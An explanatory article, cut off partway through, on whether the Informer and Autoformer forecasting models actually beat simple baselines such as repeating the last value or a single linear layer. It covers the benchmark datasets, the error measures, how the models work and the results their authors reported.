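# Do Informer and Autoformer beat simple baselines in long-horizon forecasting? The evaluation dispute since 2021

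## The forecasting task, the nine datasets and the simple baselines

Long-horizon forecasting is the prediction of many future values of a time series at once, often several hundred. For example, forecasting an electrical transformer's temperature for every hour of the next 30 days requires 720 values. *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that most earlier neural methods were designed for 48 steps or fewer. It adapted the Transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, to much longer horizons. *Autoformer* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second Transformer-like model, and both papers reported large gains in accuracy. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) then reported that a single linear layer beat both models, and that repeating the last observed value also beat them on exchange rates.

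The dispute that followed contains two easily confused questions: whether Informer and Autoformer beat simple baselines, and whether forecasters built on attention, the Transformer's central operation, do so in general. Both answers depend on details of the task, the data and the scoring.

### The task

Each dataset has C series, called channels, recorded at the same times. The model takes the last L values of each channel (the look-back window) and predicts the next T values (the horizon). In most experiments, L is 96 and T is 96, 192, 336 or 720. The weekly influenza series are much shorter, so L is usually 36 and T ranges from 24 to 60.

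Researchers split each dataset by time. They fit the model on the earliest part, use the next part (validation) to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep the last part for testing only. For the electricity transformer data, the parts last 12, 4 and 4 months; for the other datasets, they are usually 70, 10 and 20 per cent of the data. During testing, the window moves forward one step at a time, the model makes a forecast at every position, and researchers average the errors across all forecasts.

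A test part of N steps yields N − T + 1 forecasts of T steps each, provided the look-back window may extend into the validation part. Four months of hourly data, at 30 days a month, contain 2,880 steps and yield 2,161 forecasts of 720 steps. Nearly all of these forecasts overlap. Only four 720-step forecasts fit in the test part without overlapping, and only two fit in that of the exchange-rate data, so there are far fewer independent trials than forecasts.

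### Direct and iterated forecasting

An iterated model predicts one step, feeds the prediction back as if it were an observation, and repeats until it reaches step T. A direct model outputs all T values in one pass and is trained to minimise the error over the whole horizon.

A small calculation shows how errors build up under iteration. Suppose each value of a series equals φ times the previous value plus noise, and a fitted one-step model has the right φ but adds a constant bias b. The first prediction is off by b. The second starts from that wrong value and adds the bias again, so it is off by φb + b. After T steps the error is

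b (1 + φ + φ² + … + φᵀ⁻¹).

With φ = 1 the sum is Tb, so a bias of 0.01, hardly visible one step ahead, grows to 7.2 after 720 steps. With φ = 0.9 the sum never exceeds 10b, so the error levels off at 0.1. Errors therefore accumulate far more in series that hold their level than in series that return quickly to their mean.

Zeng and colleagues note that iterated forecasts have smaller variance than direct ones, and they consider iteration preferable when T is small and the one-step model is very accurate. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches within one model by replacing its decoder, which outputs the whole forecast at once, with a step-by-step one. On hourly electricity transformer data, the mean squared error at 336 steps was almost the same, 0.207 for direct forecasts and 0.201 for iterated ones. At 480 steps, it was 0.198 for direct forecasts and 0.392 for iterated ones.

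This matters for the dispute because, according to Zeng and colleagues, the non-Transformer baselines in the earlier papers all forecast iteratively. Part of the Transformers' advantage might therefore have come from direct output rather than attention. Krupakar and Kandappan (2025), in *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis*, plotted the error at each step for a range of models and found that it grew steadily in all but two. They treat this growth as error propagation, but rising error alone does not prove that errors accumulate, because distant steps are often harder to predict by any method, as the random walk below illustrates.

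### The nine datasets

Nine datasets carry almost the whole argument. The sizes below follow Zeng and colleagues; the interval for ETTm1 and ETTm2 is a correction.

| Dataset | Channels | Time steps | Interval | Content and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 | 17,420 each | 1 hour | Oil temperature and six load measurements from two electricity transformers in China, 2016–2018; Zhou and colleagues |
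| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 | 69,680 each | 15 minutes | The same two transformers |
| Electricity | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour | Consumption of 321 customers, 2012–2014; UCI Machine Learning Repository |
| Traffic | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour | Road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways; California Department of Transportation |
| Weather | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes | Meteorological readings for 2020; Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry, Jena |
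| Exchange-Rate | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day | Exchange rates of eight countries; released with LSTNet, an earlier neural forecaster |
| ILI | 7 | 966 | 1 week | Influenza-like illness among US patients; Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |

The datasets vary widely in size, from fewer than 7,000 values in ILI to about 15 million in Traffic. The name "Weather" refers to two different datasets. The Informer paper uses hourly records from nearly 1,600 places in the United States, while later papers use a German dataset, so their Weather scores are not comparable with those in the Informer paper.

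ETTm1 and ETTm2 contain readings taken every 15 minutes, but Zeng and colleagues list them at 5 minutes. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, also list 5 minutes, although they label their own plot of ETTm2 as 15-minute data. Zhou and colleagues, who collected the data, describe ETTm1 as 15-minute data, and Wu, Xu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials*, describe both sets that way. Each set has 69,680 readings, exactly four times the 17,420 in the hourly version, which covers the same two years. At 5-minute intervals, 69,680 readings would cover only 242 days. The confusion may come from a loosely worded description of the data, which OpenML, a repository of machine-learning datasets, reproduces. In that description, each point is "recorded every minute (marked by m)", but there are four points to the hour.

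The slip doesn't change the published scores, but it misstates the time spans they cover. On ETTm, a horizon of 96 steps is one day, not eight hours, and 720 steps is seven and a half days. The look-back windows that Zeng and colleagues describe as 2 to 24 hours span 6 to 72 hours. A baseline that copies the previous day has to go back 96 steps, because going back 288 would copy values from three days earlier.

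### Measures of error

Almost every paper in the dispute reports two measures. Write e for the difference between an observed and a predicted value, and n for the number of such differences over all steps, channels and test windows. Then

MSE = (1/n) Σ e²

MAE = (1/n) Σ |e|

The mean squared error weights large errors heavily, so one error of 4 adds as much as sixteen errors of 1. The mean absolute error counts each error in proportion to its size.

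Both depend on the unit of measurement, so researchers first standardise each channel by replacing every value y with z = (y − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Scores are then relative to each channel's spread, so no channel dominates the average merely because its numbers are large.

Standardising also supplies a rough reference point. A forecaster that always predicts the training mean predicts z = 0, and its MSE is the average of z², which on the training part is 1 by construction. On the test part, with mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′, the same forecast scores

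[σ′² + (μ′ − μ)²] / σ².

This equals 1 if the test data are distributed like the training data. It rises to 2 if the mean moves by one training standard deviation and the spread stays the same. It falls to 0.25 if the mean stays the same and the spread halves, in which case a model with an MSE of 0.4 does worse than a constant. Zeng and colleagues found a clear shift between training and test data in ETTh1, ETTh2 and ILI. On ILI, none of the nine methods they compared had an MSE below 1.4.

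Outside this literature, forecasters often prefer the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced. It divides the MAE of a forecast by the average error that a naive forecast makes on the training series:

MASE = MAE / [ (1/(n − m)) Σ |y(t) − y(t − m)| ]

Here n is the length of the training series, the sum runs from t = m + 1 to n, and m is 1 for a plain naive forecast or the length of the cycle for a seasonal one. The units cancel, so errors can be compared across series of different scales. With m = 1, the denominator measures one-step-ahead errors, so a MASE above 1 at a horizon of 720 steps does not mean that the naive forecast would have done better at that horizon. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers also disputed whether these measures and the nine datasets can settle the question.

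### The simple baselines

Repeat, also known as the naive forecast, predicts the last observed value at every future step. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last full cycle. With a daily cycle, it predicts today's 3 p.m. value for 3 p.m. tomorrow and every day after. Neither method needs training, but the seasonal version needs the cycle length m and a look-back window at least that long.

Autoregression is the classical statistical model. It predicts the next value as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last p values,

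ŷ(t+1) = c + φ₁ y(t) + φ₂ y(t−1) + … + φₚ y(t−p+1),

and reaches longer horizons by iteration. The linear layer of Zeng and colleagues is its direct counterpart. It multiplies the L past values of a channel by a matrix W with T rows and L columns, so that each future step has its own weighted sum of the past. All channels share the same W, and no channel influences another. At L = 96 and T = 720 the matrix has 69,120 weights, where the same researchers count about 14 million parameters for Informer and 15 million for Autoformer. Two variants of the layer, DLinear and NLinear, first apply a simple transformation to the input.

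A series that repeats the values 4, 6, 4, 2 shows how these baselines differ when each one forecasts the next four values from the last four.

- Repeat predicts 2, 2, 2, 2. The errors are 2, 4, 2 and 0, and the MSE is 24/4 = 6.
- The mean of the series, 4, is off by 0, 2, 0 and 2 in absolute terms, for an MSE of 2.
- The seasonal naive forecast with m = 4 predicts 4, 6, 4, 2 and makes no error.
- An autoregression on two past values also makes none, because each value equals 8 minus the value two steps before.
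- A linear layer succeeds with W equal to the identity matrix, which copies the window.

Repeat does especially badly from this starting point because the last value is a trough. Averaged over all four starting points, its MSE is 4, still twice that of the mean forecast.

On a random walk the ranking reverses, and Repeat beats the seasonal naive forecast. Suppose a coin toss moves the series up or down by 1 at each step, the window is 3, 4, 5, 6 and the future is 7, 6, 5, 6. Repeat predicts 6 throughout, with errors 1, 0, −1 and 0 and an MSE of 0.5. The seasonal naive forecast predicts 3, 4, 5, 6, with errors 4, 2, 0 and 0 and an MSE of 5. This is only one path, but Repeat also has the lower expected error. The expected squared difference between two points of this walk equals the number of steps between them. Repeat's expected squared errors are therefore 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5,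 while the seasonal forecast always uses the value from four steps earlier, so its expected squared error is 4 at every step. Because the tosses are unpredictable, no method can have a lower expected squared error than Repeat.

Real series lie between these extremes. For a standardised series with a stable mean and spread, Repeat's expected squared error at step h is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between values h steps apart, so Repeat beats the training mean only where ρ exceeds one half. On Electricity, which has daily and weekly cycles, Zeng and colleagues measured an MSE of 1.588 for Repeat at 96 steps. The training mean should score about 1 if the test data resemble the training data. On Exchange-Rate, which has no obvious periodicity, they measured 0.081 at 96 steps, and 0.167, 0.305 and 0.823 at 192, 336 and 720. For a random walk, the average error grows in proportion to the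 horizon T, so scaling up the 96-step error would give about 0.16, 0.28 and 0.61. Exchange-Rate therefore behaves much like a random walk up to 336 steps but drifts further than one at 720.

Textbooks match baselines to data in the same way. The chapter *Low-hanging fruit* calls the seasonal naive forecast optimal when each value equals the one a cycle earlier plus random noise, and *Some simple forecasting methods* acknowledges that a method this simple is sometimes the best available.

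The linear layer contains the other baselines as special cases. If its weight matrix has ones in the last column and zeros elsewhere, it is Repeat. If each row instead has a single one in the appropriate column, it gives the seasonal naive forecast. Substituting each step of an iterated autoregression into the next also gives a fixed weighted sum of past values, plus a constant. A linear layer that minimizes squared error on the training windows therefore has no higher error on them than Repeat or the seasonal naive forecast. It can still do worse on test data, because it has to estimate thousands of weights that the naive methods fix in advance.

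### Self-attention

A linear layer uses the same weights for every window, while a Transformer computes the weights for combining past values from the contents of each window. It turns each of the L time steps into a vector, then applies learned linear maps to get a query, a key and a value vector for each step. To update one step, the model takes the dot product of that step's query with every step's key, divides by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, and applies the softmax function, which converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The step's output is the average of all the value vectors under these weights. With the vectors stacked into matrices, the operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Because it compares every query with every key, time and memory grow with L². A window of 96 steps requires 9,216 dot products, and one of 720 steps requires 518,400. Shuffling the steps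 doesn't change the output each one receives, so Transformers represent order by adding a positional encoding, a vector that depends on a step's place in the sequence. A linear layer doesn't need this because each column of W belongs to a fixed distance from the present.

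## 2021: how Informer and Autoformer work and what their authors reported

Informer and Autoformer both avoid the computation of full self-attention, which grows with the square of the input length. Informer keeps attention but computes it in full for only a few steps. Autoformer replaces attention with a search for repeating cycles and separates out the trend at every stage. Informer won a best paper award at the 2021 AAAI conference, according to *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Informer* (2023), a tutorial from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-source models. Autoformer appeared later that year at NeurIPS, another leading conference.

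### Informer's sparse attention

Zhou and colleagues describe three obstacles to using an ordinary Transformer on long series. The computation in each layer grows quadratically with the length of the input, memory use grows with the number of layers, and a decoder that outputs one value at a time has to run once for every step of the horizon. Informer addresses these with sparse attention, a sequence that is shortened between layers, and a decoder that runs only once.

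Informer first uses a narrow convolution to combine the readings of all channels at a given time into one vector of 512 numbers. This mixes the channels from the start, whereas the linear layer of Zeng and colleagues processes each channel separately. Informer also adds a positional encoding and learned vectors for calendar information such as the hour, the month and holidays.

Informer's sparse attention, called ProbSparse, is based on a pattern that Zhou and colleagues found in an ordinary four-layer Transformer they trained on ETTh1. They plotted the attention weights of two heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) and saw that a few pairs of time steps carried most of the weight. When a query's weights are nearly equal, its output is close to the average of the value vectors, which the model can compute without any dot products. Only the other queries need the full calculation,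 so the model has to identify them with little computation.

Write s(i,j) for the scaled dot product of query i and key j. The sparsity score of query i is

M(i) = ln Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)) − (1/L) Σⱼ s(i,j).

Apart from a constant, this is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the query's attention weights with equal weights. The score has its minimum, ln L, when all L dot products are the same. But computing it for every query takes all L² dot products, which is the cost the method is meant to avoid. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the logarithm with the largest dot product,

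M̄(i) = maxⱼ s(i,j) − (1/L) Σⱼ s(i,j),

and estimate this from a random sample of keys. One layer works as follows:

1. For each query, the layer draws about ln L keys at random and computes the dot products with them, roughly L ln L products in all.
2. It calculates M̄ for every query from these samples.
3. It keeps the u = c ln L queries with the highest values. Zhou and colleagues set c to 5.
4. For those queries, it computes ordinary attention over all L keys.
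5. Every other query receives the plain average of all L value vectors.

With four keys, a query whose dot products are 4, 0, 0 and 0 puts 95 per cent of its weight on the first key and has M̄ = 4 − 1 = 3. A query whose dot products are all 1 gives every key the same weight and has M̄ = 0. This second query's exact output is the average of the value vectors, so step 5 introduces no error for it.

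At L = 96, the layer keeps about 23 queries and gives the other 73 the same average. It then adds its input back to its output, so those 73 steps don't become identical. The number of dot products falls from 9,216 to about 2,650. At L = 720, the layer keeps about 33 queries, and the number falls from 518,400 to about 28,500. Zhou and colleagues report O(L log L) time and memory, so the saving grows with the length of the window.

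At L = 96, ln L is about 4.6, so if a query depends on a single key, its sample has only about a 5 per cent chance of including that key. If the sample misses the key, the query will probably get the average. The proof that the approximate score usually ranks queries correctly assumes normally distributed keys. Hugging Face's published code draws a much larger sample, for stability. When the query and key lengths are equal, that sample is as large as the window, so the scoring step alone takes L² dot products, as in full attention.

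### Shorter layers and a decoder that runs once

Because so many steps receive the same average, much of a layer's output is redundant. Between encoder layers, Informer therefore applies what Zhou and colleagues call distilling:

X′ = MaxPool(ELU(Conv1d(X))).

The convolution combines three neighbouring positions, and ELU is a simple nonlinear function. Max-pooling moves along the sequence two positions at a time and keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, which halves the sequence's length. A window of 96 steps shrinks to 48 positions after the first layer and 24 after the second. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … stays below 2, the whole stack needs less than twice the memory of its first layer. A second, one-layer stack processes only a quarter of the window, and the encoder joins the two outputs.

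The decoder receives known values followed by one placeholder for each future step. Each placeholder has its value set to zero but carries the calendar information for its step. For example, to forecast 168 hours of an electrical transformer's temperature, the decoder gets the last 120 known hours and 168 placeholders. A final linear layer then turns all the placeholders into predictions in a single pass.

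Zhou and colleagues also tested forecasts that began after a gap following the last observation. At a horizon of 336 hours, a gap of 72 hours raised the MSE only from 0.207 to 0.216. They took this as evidence that the decoder captures long-range dependencies. The result would equally fit a model that relies mostly on the calendar and the general level of the input window, and little on the latest readings.

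### Informer's experiments

The experiments used ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1, two years of the Electricity data, and the American weather records that later papers dropped. The horizons ran from 24 to 720 steps on most datasets, to 672 on ETTm1 and to 960 on Electricity. Zhou and colleagues used grid search to choose Informer's number of layers and heads and its window length, which had seven candidate values between 24 and 720 steps (672 on ETTm1). For the recurrent baselines, they searched over input lengths and layer sizes and otherwise kept the recommended settings. They trained for at most eight epochs and averaged the scores over five runs, each with a different split of training and validation data.

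In the univariate experiments, each model forecast a single series, such as the oil temperature or the consumption of one electricity customer. The baselines were:

- ARIMA, which extends autoregression by modelling differences between successive values;
- Prophet, which fits a trend and seasonal curves;
- DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts a probability distribution;
- LSTMa, a recurrent network with an attention mechanism;
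- LogTrans and Reformer, two Transformers with cheaper forms of attention.

The comparison also included a version of Informer with full attention. Two error measures on 25 combinations of dataset and horizon gave 50 comparisons. Informer had the lowest error in 32, its full-attention version in 12 and DeepAR in 6. DeepAR's six were all on Electricity at horizons up to 336. At 720 steps, Informer's MSE was 60.1 per cent below LSTMa's and on average 65.1 per cent below that of DeepAR, ARIMA and Prophet.

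That last average combines very different results. On the four datasets with a 720-step horizon, the reduction calculated from the published scores was about 32 per cent against DeepAR, 68 per cent against ARIMA and 90 per cent against Prophet. Prophet's MSE at this horizon was between 2.7 and 4.2, far above the value of about 1 expected from forecasting the training mean. ARIMA's scores on ETTh2 also look odd. Its MSE fell from 3.554 at 24 steps to 2.878 at 720, although its MAE rose from 0.445 to 1.044. An MSE of 3.554 with an MAE of 0.445 means a few enormous errors dominated the score, perhaps because some fitted models were unstable. Beating Prophet and ARIMA was therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

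The multivariate experiments, in which each model forecast all channels together, had no statistical baseline. Zhou and colleagues considered some of the univariate methods inappropriate for this task. They compared Informer with LSTMa, LSTNet (a network with convolutional and recurrent layers), LogTrans, Reformer and a version of Informer with full attention. Informer had the lowest error in 33 of 50 comparisons. Its MSE averaged 26.6 per cent below that of LSTMa and LSTNet at 168 steps, and 34.3 per cent below at 720.

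These are relative gains, and some of the absolute errors were large. On ETTh2, Informer's MSE was 1.457 at 48 steps, 3.489 at 168 and 3.467 at 720. On ETTh1, its MSE exceeded 1 at 336 steps. A constant forecast might also have scored above 1, because the ETTh data shift between the training and test periods, but the paper doesn't report one.

Informer's sparse attention and distilling saved memory more than they improved accuracy. In univariate tests on ETTh1 with a horizon of 336 and a 720-step window, the MSE was 0.225 with sparse attention and 0.214 with full attention. Sparse attention could also process a 1,440-step window, where full attention ran out of memory, but its MSE of 0.216 was still no better than full attention's at 720 steps. In four of six comparisons at equal window length, the MSE was lower without distilling. But distilling allowed a window of 1,200 steps, which lowered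 the MSE at a horizon of 480 to 0.174, below anything the model reached without it. Informer did better with long windows in these tests, which matters because Wu and colleagues later tested it with a short one.

### Autoformer's split into trend and seasonal parts

Forecasters have long split series into a trend and a seasonal part before modelling them. Wu and colleagues moved this split inside the network and repeated it after each main operation. For a sequence X,

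trend = AvgPool(Padding(X))

seasonal = X − trend.

AvgPool is a moving average, in this case over 25 steps, and the padding keeps the length unchanged.

For example, hourly readings might rise by 0.01 an hour and also follow a daily cycle, cos(2πt/24). Any 25 consecutive hours contain one full day, over which the cycle averages to zero, and one extra hour. Away from the padded ends, the moving average therefore separates the line and the cycle almost completely. It returns the rising line minus 4 per cent of the cycle, which leaves 1.04 times the cycle as the seasonal part.

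The moving average removes the daily cycle from hourly data so well because its 25-step window covers about a day. On ETTm2, the electricity transformer data in the paper's main table, readings are 15 minutes apart, so the window covers just over six hours. At that interval, a moving average applied directly to a daily sine wave leaves 89 per cent of the wave's amplitude in the "trend". The network also applies the split to its learned internal series, which may behave differently, but the parts it labels trend and seasonal need not match what a statistician would mean by those terms.

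Autoformer's encoder discards each trend it splits off and passes on only the seasonal part. The decoder starts from the second half of the input window, split in the same way. It extends both parts over the horizon with placeholders, using zeros for the seasonal part and the mean of recent values for the trend. Each decoder layer makes three more splits, multiplies the new trends by learned weights and adds them to a running total. The forecast is the final seasonal part, converted back to the original channels, plus the accumulated trend.

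With this design, Autoformer would still forecast the recent mean of each channel if the learned parts of its decoder contributed nothing. Informer has no such path from input to output, so its last layer has to produce the right level by itself.

### Auto-Correlation, with a period of 24

In place of attention, Autoformer measures how well a series matches a delayed copy of itself. For queries Q and keys K of length L, the autocorrelation at delay τ is

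R(τ) = (1/L) Σₜ Q(t) K(t − τ).

The Auto-Correlation layer then proceeds in four steps:

1. It computes R(τ) for all delays at once with the fast Fourier transform, an efficient way of breaking a series into waves of different frequencies. It transforms both series, multiplies one by the complex conjugate of the other and transforms the product back, which takes on the order of L log L operations.
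2. It keeps the k delays with the largest R, where k is c log L rounded down and c lies between 1 and 3.
3. It applies the softmax function to those k values of R, which gives one weight per delay.
4. It shifts the entire value series by each chosen delay, moving entries that fall off one end to the other, and adds up the shifted copies using the weights.

Autoformer's auto-correlation layer applies one weight per delay to the whole series, whereas ordinary attention has a separate weight for every pair of time steps.

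Suppose the window holds 96 hourly values of cos(2πt/24), which is four full days, and the learned maps leave the series unchanged, so the queries, keys and values are identical. The autocorrelation is then R(τ) = ½ cos(2πτ/24).

| Delay in hours | R(τ) |
|---|---|
| 24, 48, 72, 96 | 0.500 |
| 23, 25 | 0.483 |
| 18 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.500 |

With c = 1, k is 4, which is the natural logarithm of 96 (4.56) rounded down. The layer picks the delays 24, 48, 72 and 96 and gives each a weight of one quarter. A delay of 96 returns every value to its starting place, so that copy is the same as the original. Each hour of the output is the average of the readings at that hour on all four days. If small irregularities make the 3 p.m. readings 1.0, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.1, all four 3 p.m. positions receive about 1.05. The seasonal naive forecast is similar but copies only the last day.

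With c = 3, the layer must select 13 delays. Only four are multiples of 24, so the other nine are close neighbours such as 23 and 25 hours. Their weights are nearly as large, since 0.483 is close to 0.5, so the layer outputs a slightly blurred daily average.

The example depends on a window that holds several cycles. In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues used a 96-step window, which covers four days of hourly data but only one day of ETTm2 and 16 hours of Weather. On those two datasets, the encoder cannot align one full day with another. The decoder works on a longer sequence, but most of it starts as placeholders.

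The reported scores also come from a simplified version of the layer. For speed, Wu and colleagues averaged the autocorrelations over all heads and internal channels and, during training, over all the windows in a batch, so all 32 windows in a training batch share delays and weights. They argue that this gives a more global judgement of the delays, since all the windows come from the same dataset. The averaging also makes the layer less dependent on any one window, and so somewhat closer to a linear layer with fixed weights.

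### Autoformer's experiments

Wu and colleagues ran multivariate experiments on six datasets: ETTm2, Electricity, Exchange-Rate, Traffic, the German Weather data and ILI. Every model had the now usual window of 96 steps (36 on ILI) and forecast the four usual horizons. The baselines were Informer, LogTrans, Reformer, LSTNet, a plain LSTM network and the convolutional network TCN. All the Transformers had two encoder layers, one decoder layer and Informer's one-pass output. Training stopped within ten epochs, and they ran each experiment three times. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they report no grid search, though they tested several values of c and several window lengths for Autoformer.

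Autoformer had the lowest MSE in all 24 combinations of dataset and horizon, but LogTrans or Informer had a slightly lower MAE at three of the four horizons on Traffic. The table gives the MSE at 336 steps (60 for ILI), the settings used for the paper's headline figure.

| Dataset | Autoformer | Informer | Best earlier model | Reduction against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | 0.339 | 1.363 | 1.334 (LogTrans) | 75% |
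| Electricity | 0.231 | 0.300 | 0.280 (LogTrans) | 18% |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.509 | 1.672 | 1.357 (Reformer) | 62% |
| Traffic | 0.622 | 0.777 | 0.733 (LogTrans) | 15% |
| Weather | 0.359 | 0.578 | 0.455 (LSTM) | 21% |
| ILI | 2.770 | 5.264 | 4.882 (Reformer) | 43% |

Wu and colleagues report the average of these six reductions as 38 per cent (the unrounded scores give 39). That average uses only one horizon per dataset. Across all 24 combinations of dataset and horizon, the average reduction is lower, at about 33 per cent, or about 42 per cent against Informer alone. Informer was not the best earlier model in any row of the table, and on Weather a plain LSTM beat all three older Transformers.

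The margins also varied with the horizon. On Exchange-Rate at 720 steps, Wu and colleagues report an MSE of 1.447 for Autoformer and 1.510 for Reformer, with standard deviations of 0.084 and 0.071 over the three runs. That difference is too small to rank the two models.

The short window may have put Informer at a disadvantage, but it cannot explain most of Autoformer's lead on ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1. Wu and colleagues found that Autoformer gained little from longer windows. On ETTm2 at a horizon of 336, its MSE rose from 0.339 with 96 steps to 0.419 with 720, and on Electricity it was lowest with 192. Informer had improved with longer windows in Zhou and colleagues' univariate tests, so a fixed 96 steps may have suited Autoformer better. But an appendix compares Autoformer, still with 96 steps, with the Informer scores that Zhou and colleagues had published for the three datasets after choosing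 the window by search. At a horizon of 336, Autoformer's MSE was 0.505 on ETTh1 and 0.471 on ETTh2, compared with 1.128 and 2.723 for Informer. Informer had the lower error only at the shortest horizon of ETTm1, with 0.323 against 0.383.

The univariate experiments covered only ETT and Exchange-Rate but used stronger baselines. Wu and colleagues added DeepAR, Prophet, ARIMA and N-BEATS, a deep network of fully connected layers, to the three older Transformers. N-BEATS came close on ETT, with an MSE of 0.120 against Autoformer's 0.118 at 192 steps and 0.188 against 0.182 at 720. It also outputs its whole horizon at once, so it is an exception to Zeng and colleagues' remark that the non-Transformer baselines all forecast iteratively.

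On Exchange-Rate at 96 steps, ARIMA had an MSE of 0.112, less than half of Autoformer's 0.241. At 192 steps the two were close, with ARIMA at 0.304 and Autoformer at 0.273, and at longer horizons Autoformer was clearly better. Wu and colleagues attributed ARIMA's result at 96 steps to its ability to handle non-stationary economic data, and its later decline to the intricate patterns of real series. This result was a reason to add Repeat to the comparison, since Repeat is an ARIMA model with one order of differencing and no other terms, but they did not include it.

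### Which parts of the models lowered the error

Comparing the two papers gives a rough test of how much one-pass decoding helps. Zhou and colleagues left Reformer with its step-by-step decoder but gave LogTrans Informer's one-pass decoder. On multivariate Electricity data at 336 steps, Reformer's MSE was 1.601 and LogTrans's was 0.373. When Wu and colleagues gave both models the one-pass decoder, Reformer scored 0.350 and LogTrans 0.280. The papers used different stretches of the data and different settings, so only the ratio between the two models' errors can be compared. Reformer's error fell from more than four times LogTrans's to 1.25 times. Much of Reformer's high error in the Informer paper therefore probably came from its decoder rather than its form of attention.

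Autoformer changed both the architecture and the attention mechanism, and Wu and colleagues ran tests that separate the two. They put the attention of older models into Autoformer's architecture, with its repeated splits and accumulated trend. These are the MSE scores on ETTm2:

| Model | 96 | 192 | 336 | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Informer | 0.365 | 0.533 | 1.363 | 3.379 |
| Informer's attention in the new architecture | 0.354 | 0.432 | 0.481 | 0.822 |
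| Original Transformer | 0.604 | 1.060 | 1.413 | 2.672 |
| Full attention in the new architecture | 0.204 | 0.266 | 0.375 | 0.537 |
| Autoformer | 0.255 | 0.281 | 0.339 | 0.422 |

At 720 steps, the architecture alone accounts for 86 per cent of the fall in MSE from Informer to Autoformer. At 96 and 192 steps, full attention in Autoformer's architecture did better than Auto-Correlation. Wu and colleagues conclude that Auto-Correlation is the best of the mechanisms, but they base this on a table whose shortest horizon is 336 steps. At that horizon, Auto-Correlation leads for all three window lengths they tried.

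Splitting the series beforehand increased the error at 720 steps. When the authors forecast the two parts with separate Transformers and added the results, the MSE was 3.200, compared with 2.672 for a single Transformer. They attribute the advantage of the inner split to interactions between trend and season that a prior split ignores. The advantage could also come from the path that carries the recent mean into the forecast, which would help whenever the level of a series changes between training and testing. They report no experiment that removes only this path, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

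### The missing baselines and the spread of the protocol

The following table lists the models that each set of experiments compared with the proposed one, leaving out variants of the proposed model itself.

| Experiments | Statistical models | Other neural networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, univariate | ARIMA, Prophet | LSTMa, DeepAR | LogTrans, Reformer |
| Zhou and colleagues, multivariate | None | LSTMa, LSTNet | LogTrans, Reformer |
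| Wu and colleagues, univariate | ARIMA, Prophet | DeepAR, N-BEATS | Informer, LogTrans, Reformer |
| Wu and colleagues, multivariate | None | LSTNet, LSTM, TCN | Informer, LogTrans, Reformer |

Neither paper tested a direct linear model, Repeat or the seasonal naive forecast. The 38 per cent figure comes from the multivariate tables, which contain only neural networks. These tables support the claim that Autoformer was more accurate than Informer and several other networks under these settings, but they do not show whether either model was more accurate than copying the last value or the last day.

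Later papers reused much of this design. Zhou and colleagues published the ETT data and their code, which tests models by standardising each channel, moving the window forward one step at a time, and reporting MSE and MAE. In the notes to their own code, Wu and colleagues acknowledge the Informer repository as a source of code or data. They kept Informer's one-pass output, calendar inputs and error measures. They also made two lasting changes, adding five datasets and replacing Informer's searched window lengths and varied horizons with fixed ones.

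In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested their linear layers on these datasets and horizons. They compared them with Informer, Autoformer and three models of the same family: LogTrans; FEDformer, which combines the trend split with operations on frequencies; and Pyraformer, which applies attention at several time scales. Informer and Autoformer are still used as baselines outside forecasting. *FourStat* (November 2026), for example, includes both, along with FEDformer, among the baselines for a method that detects anomalies in time series.

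## 2022: one-layer linear models and a repeated last value against the Transformers

Zeng and colleagues released their comparison in May 2022. Two earlier papers had raised the suspicion that neural forecasters owed some of their success to weak baselines, but neither tested Informer or Autoformer.

### Earlier doubts

Elsayed, Thyssens and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Really Need Deep Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, asked whether gradient-boosted regression trees could match eight recent forecasting models, nearly all neural networks. Gradient boosting fits many small decision trees one after another, each to the errors left by the previous trees.

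The tree models' accuracy depended heavily on their inputs. In the older set-up, a tree model predicts each value from other variables at the same moment, without using recent values. Elsayed and colleagues added a window of recent values and fitted a separate model for each future step, an approach known as direct forecasting. For 24-hour forecasts of electricity consumption, this cut the root mean squared error (RMSE) from 523.8 to 125.6, compared with 181.2 for ARIMA and 136.4 for the best of three published models. On road traffic, the trees did worse than all three until they also received calendar information, which lowered their error from 0.046 to 0.014. The best of the three had an error of 0.015 without calendar information.

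Some of the margins are doubtful. In the electricity test, the neural network LSTNet had an average error about as large as the consumption itself, so the rerun had probably failed. On solar power, the trees only narrowly beat LSTNet's published score, with 0.455 against 0.464. One attention-based model, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, beat the trees on both datasets where Elsayed and colleagues compared them, with relative errors of 5.5 against 6.7 per cent on electricity and 9.5 against 14.8 per cent on traffic. The study showed the risk of careless baselines, but it gave no reason to dismiss attention. Its longest horizon was 24 steps. It also had no last-value forecast, so it couldn't show whether the trees, which scored 0.017 on exchange rates, or two of the published models, which scored 0.018, beat Repeat there.

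In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (March 2022), Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir criticized papers at leading conferences, some of them prizewinners, for benchmarking long forecasts of seasonal series against non-seasonal models. They gave no names, but the description fits the prizewinning Informer paper, whose univariate experiments included an ARIMA model without seasonal terms.

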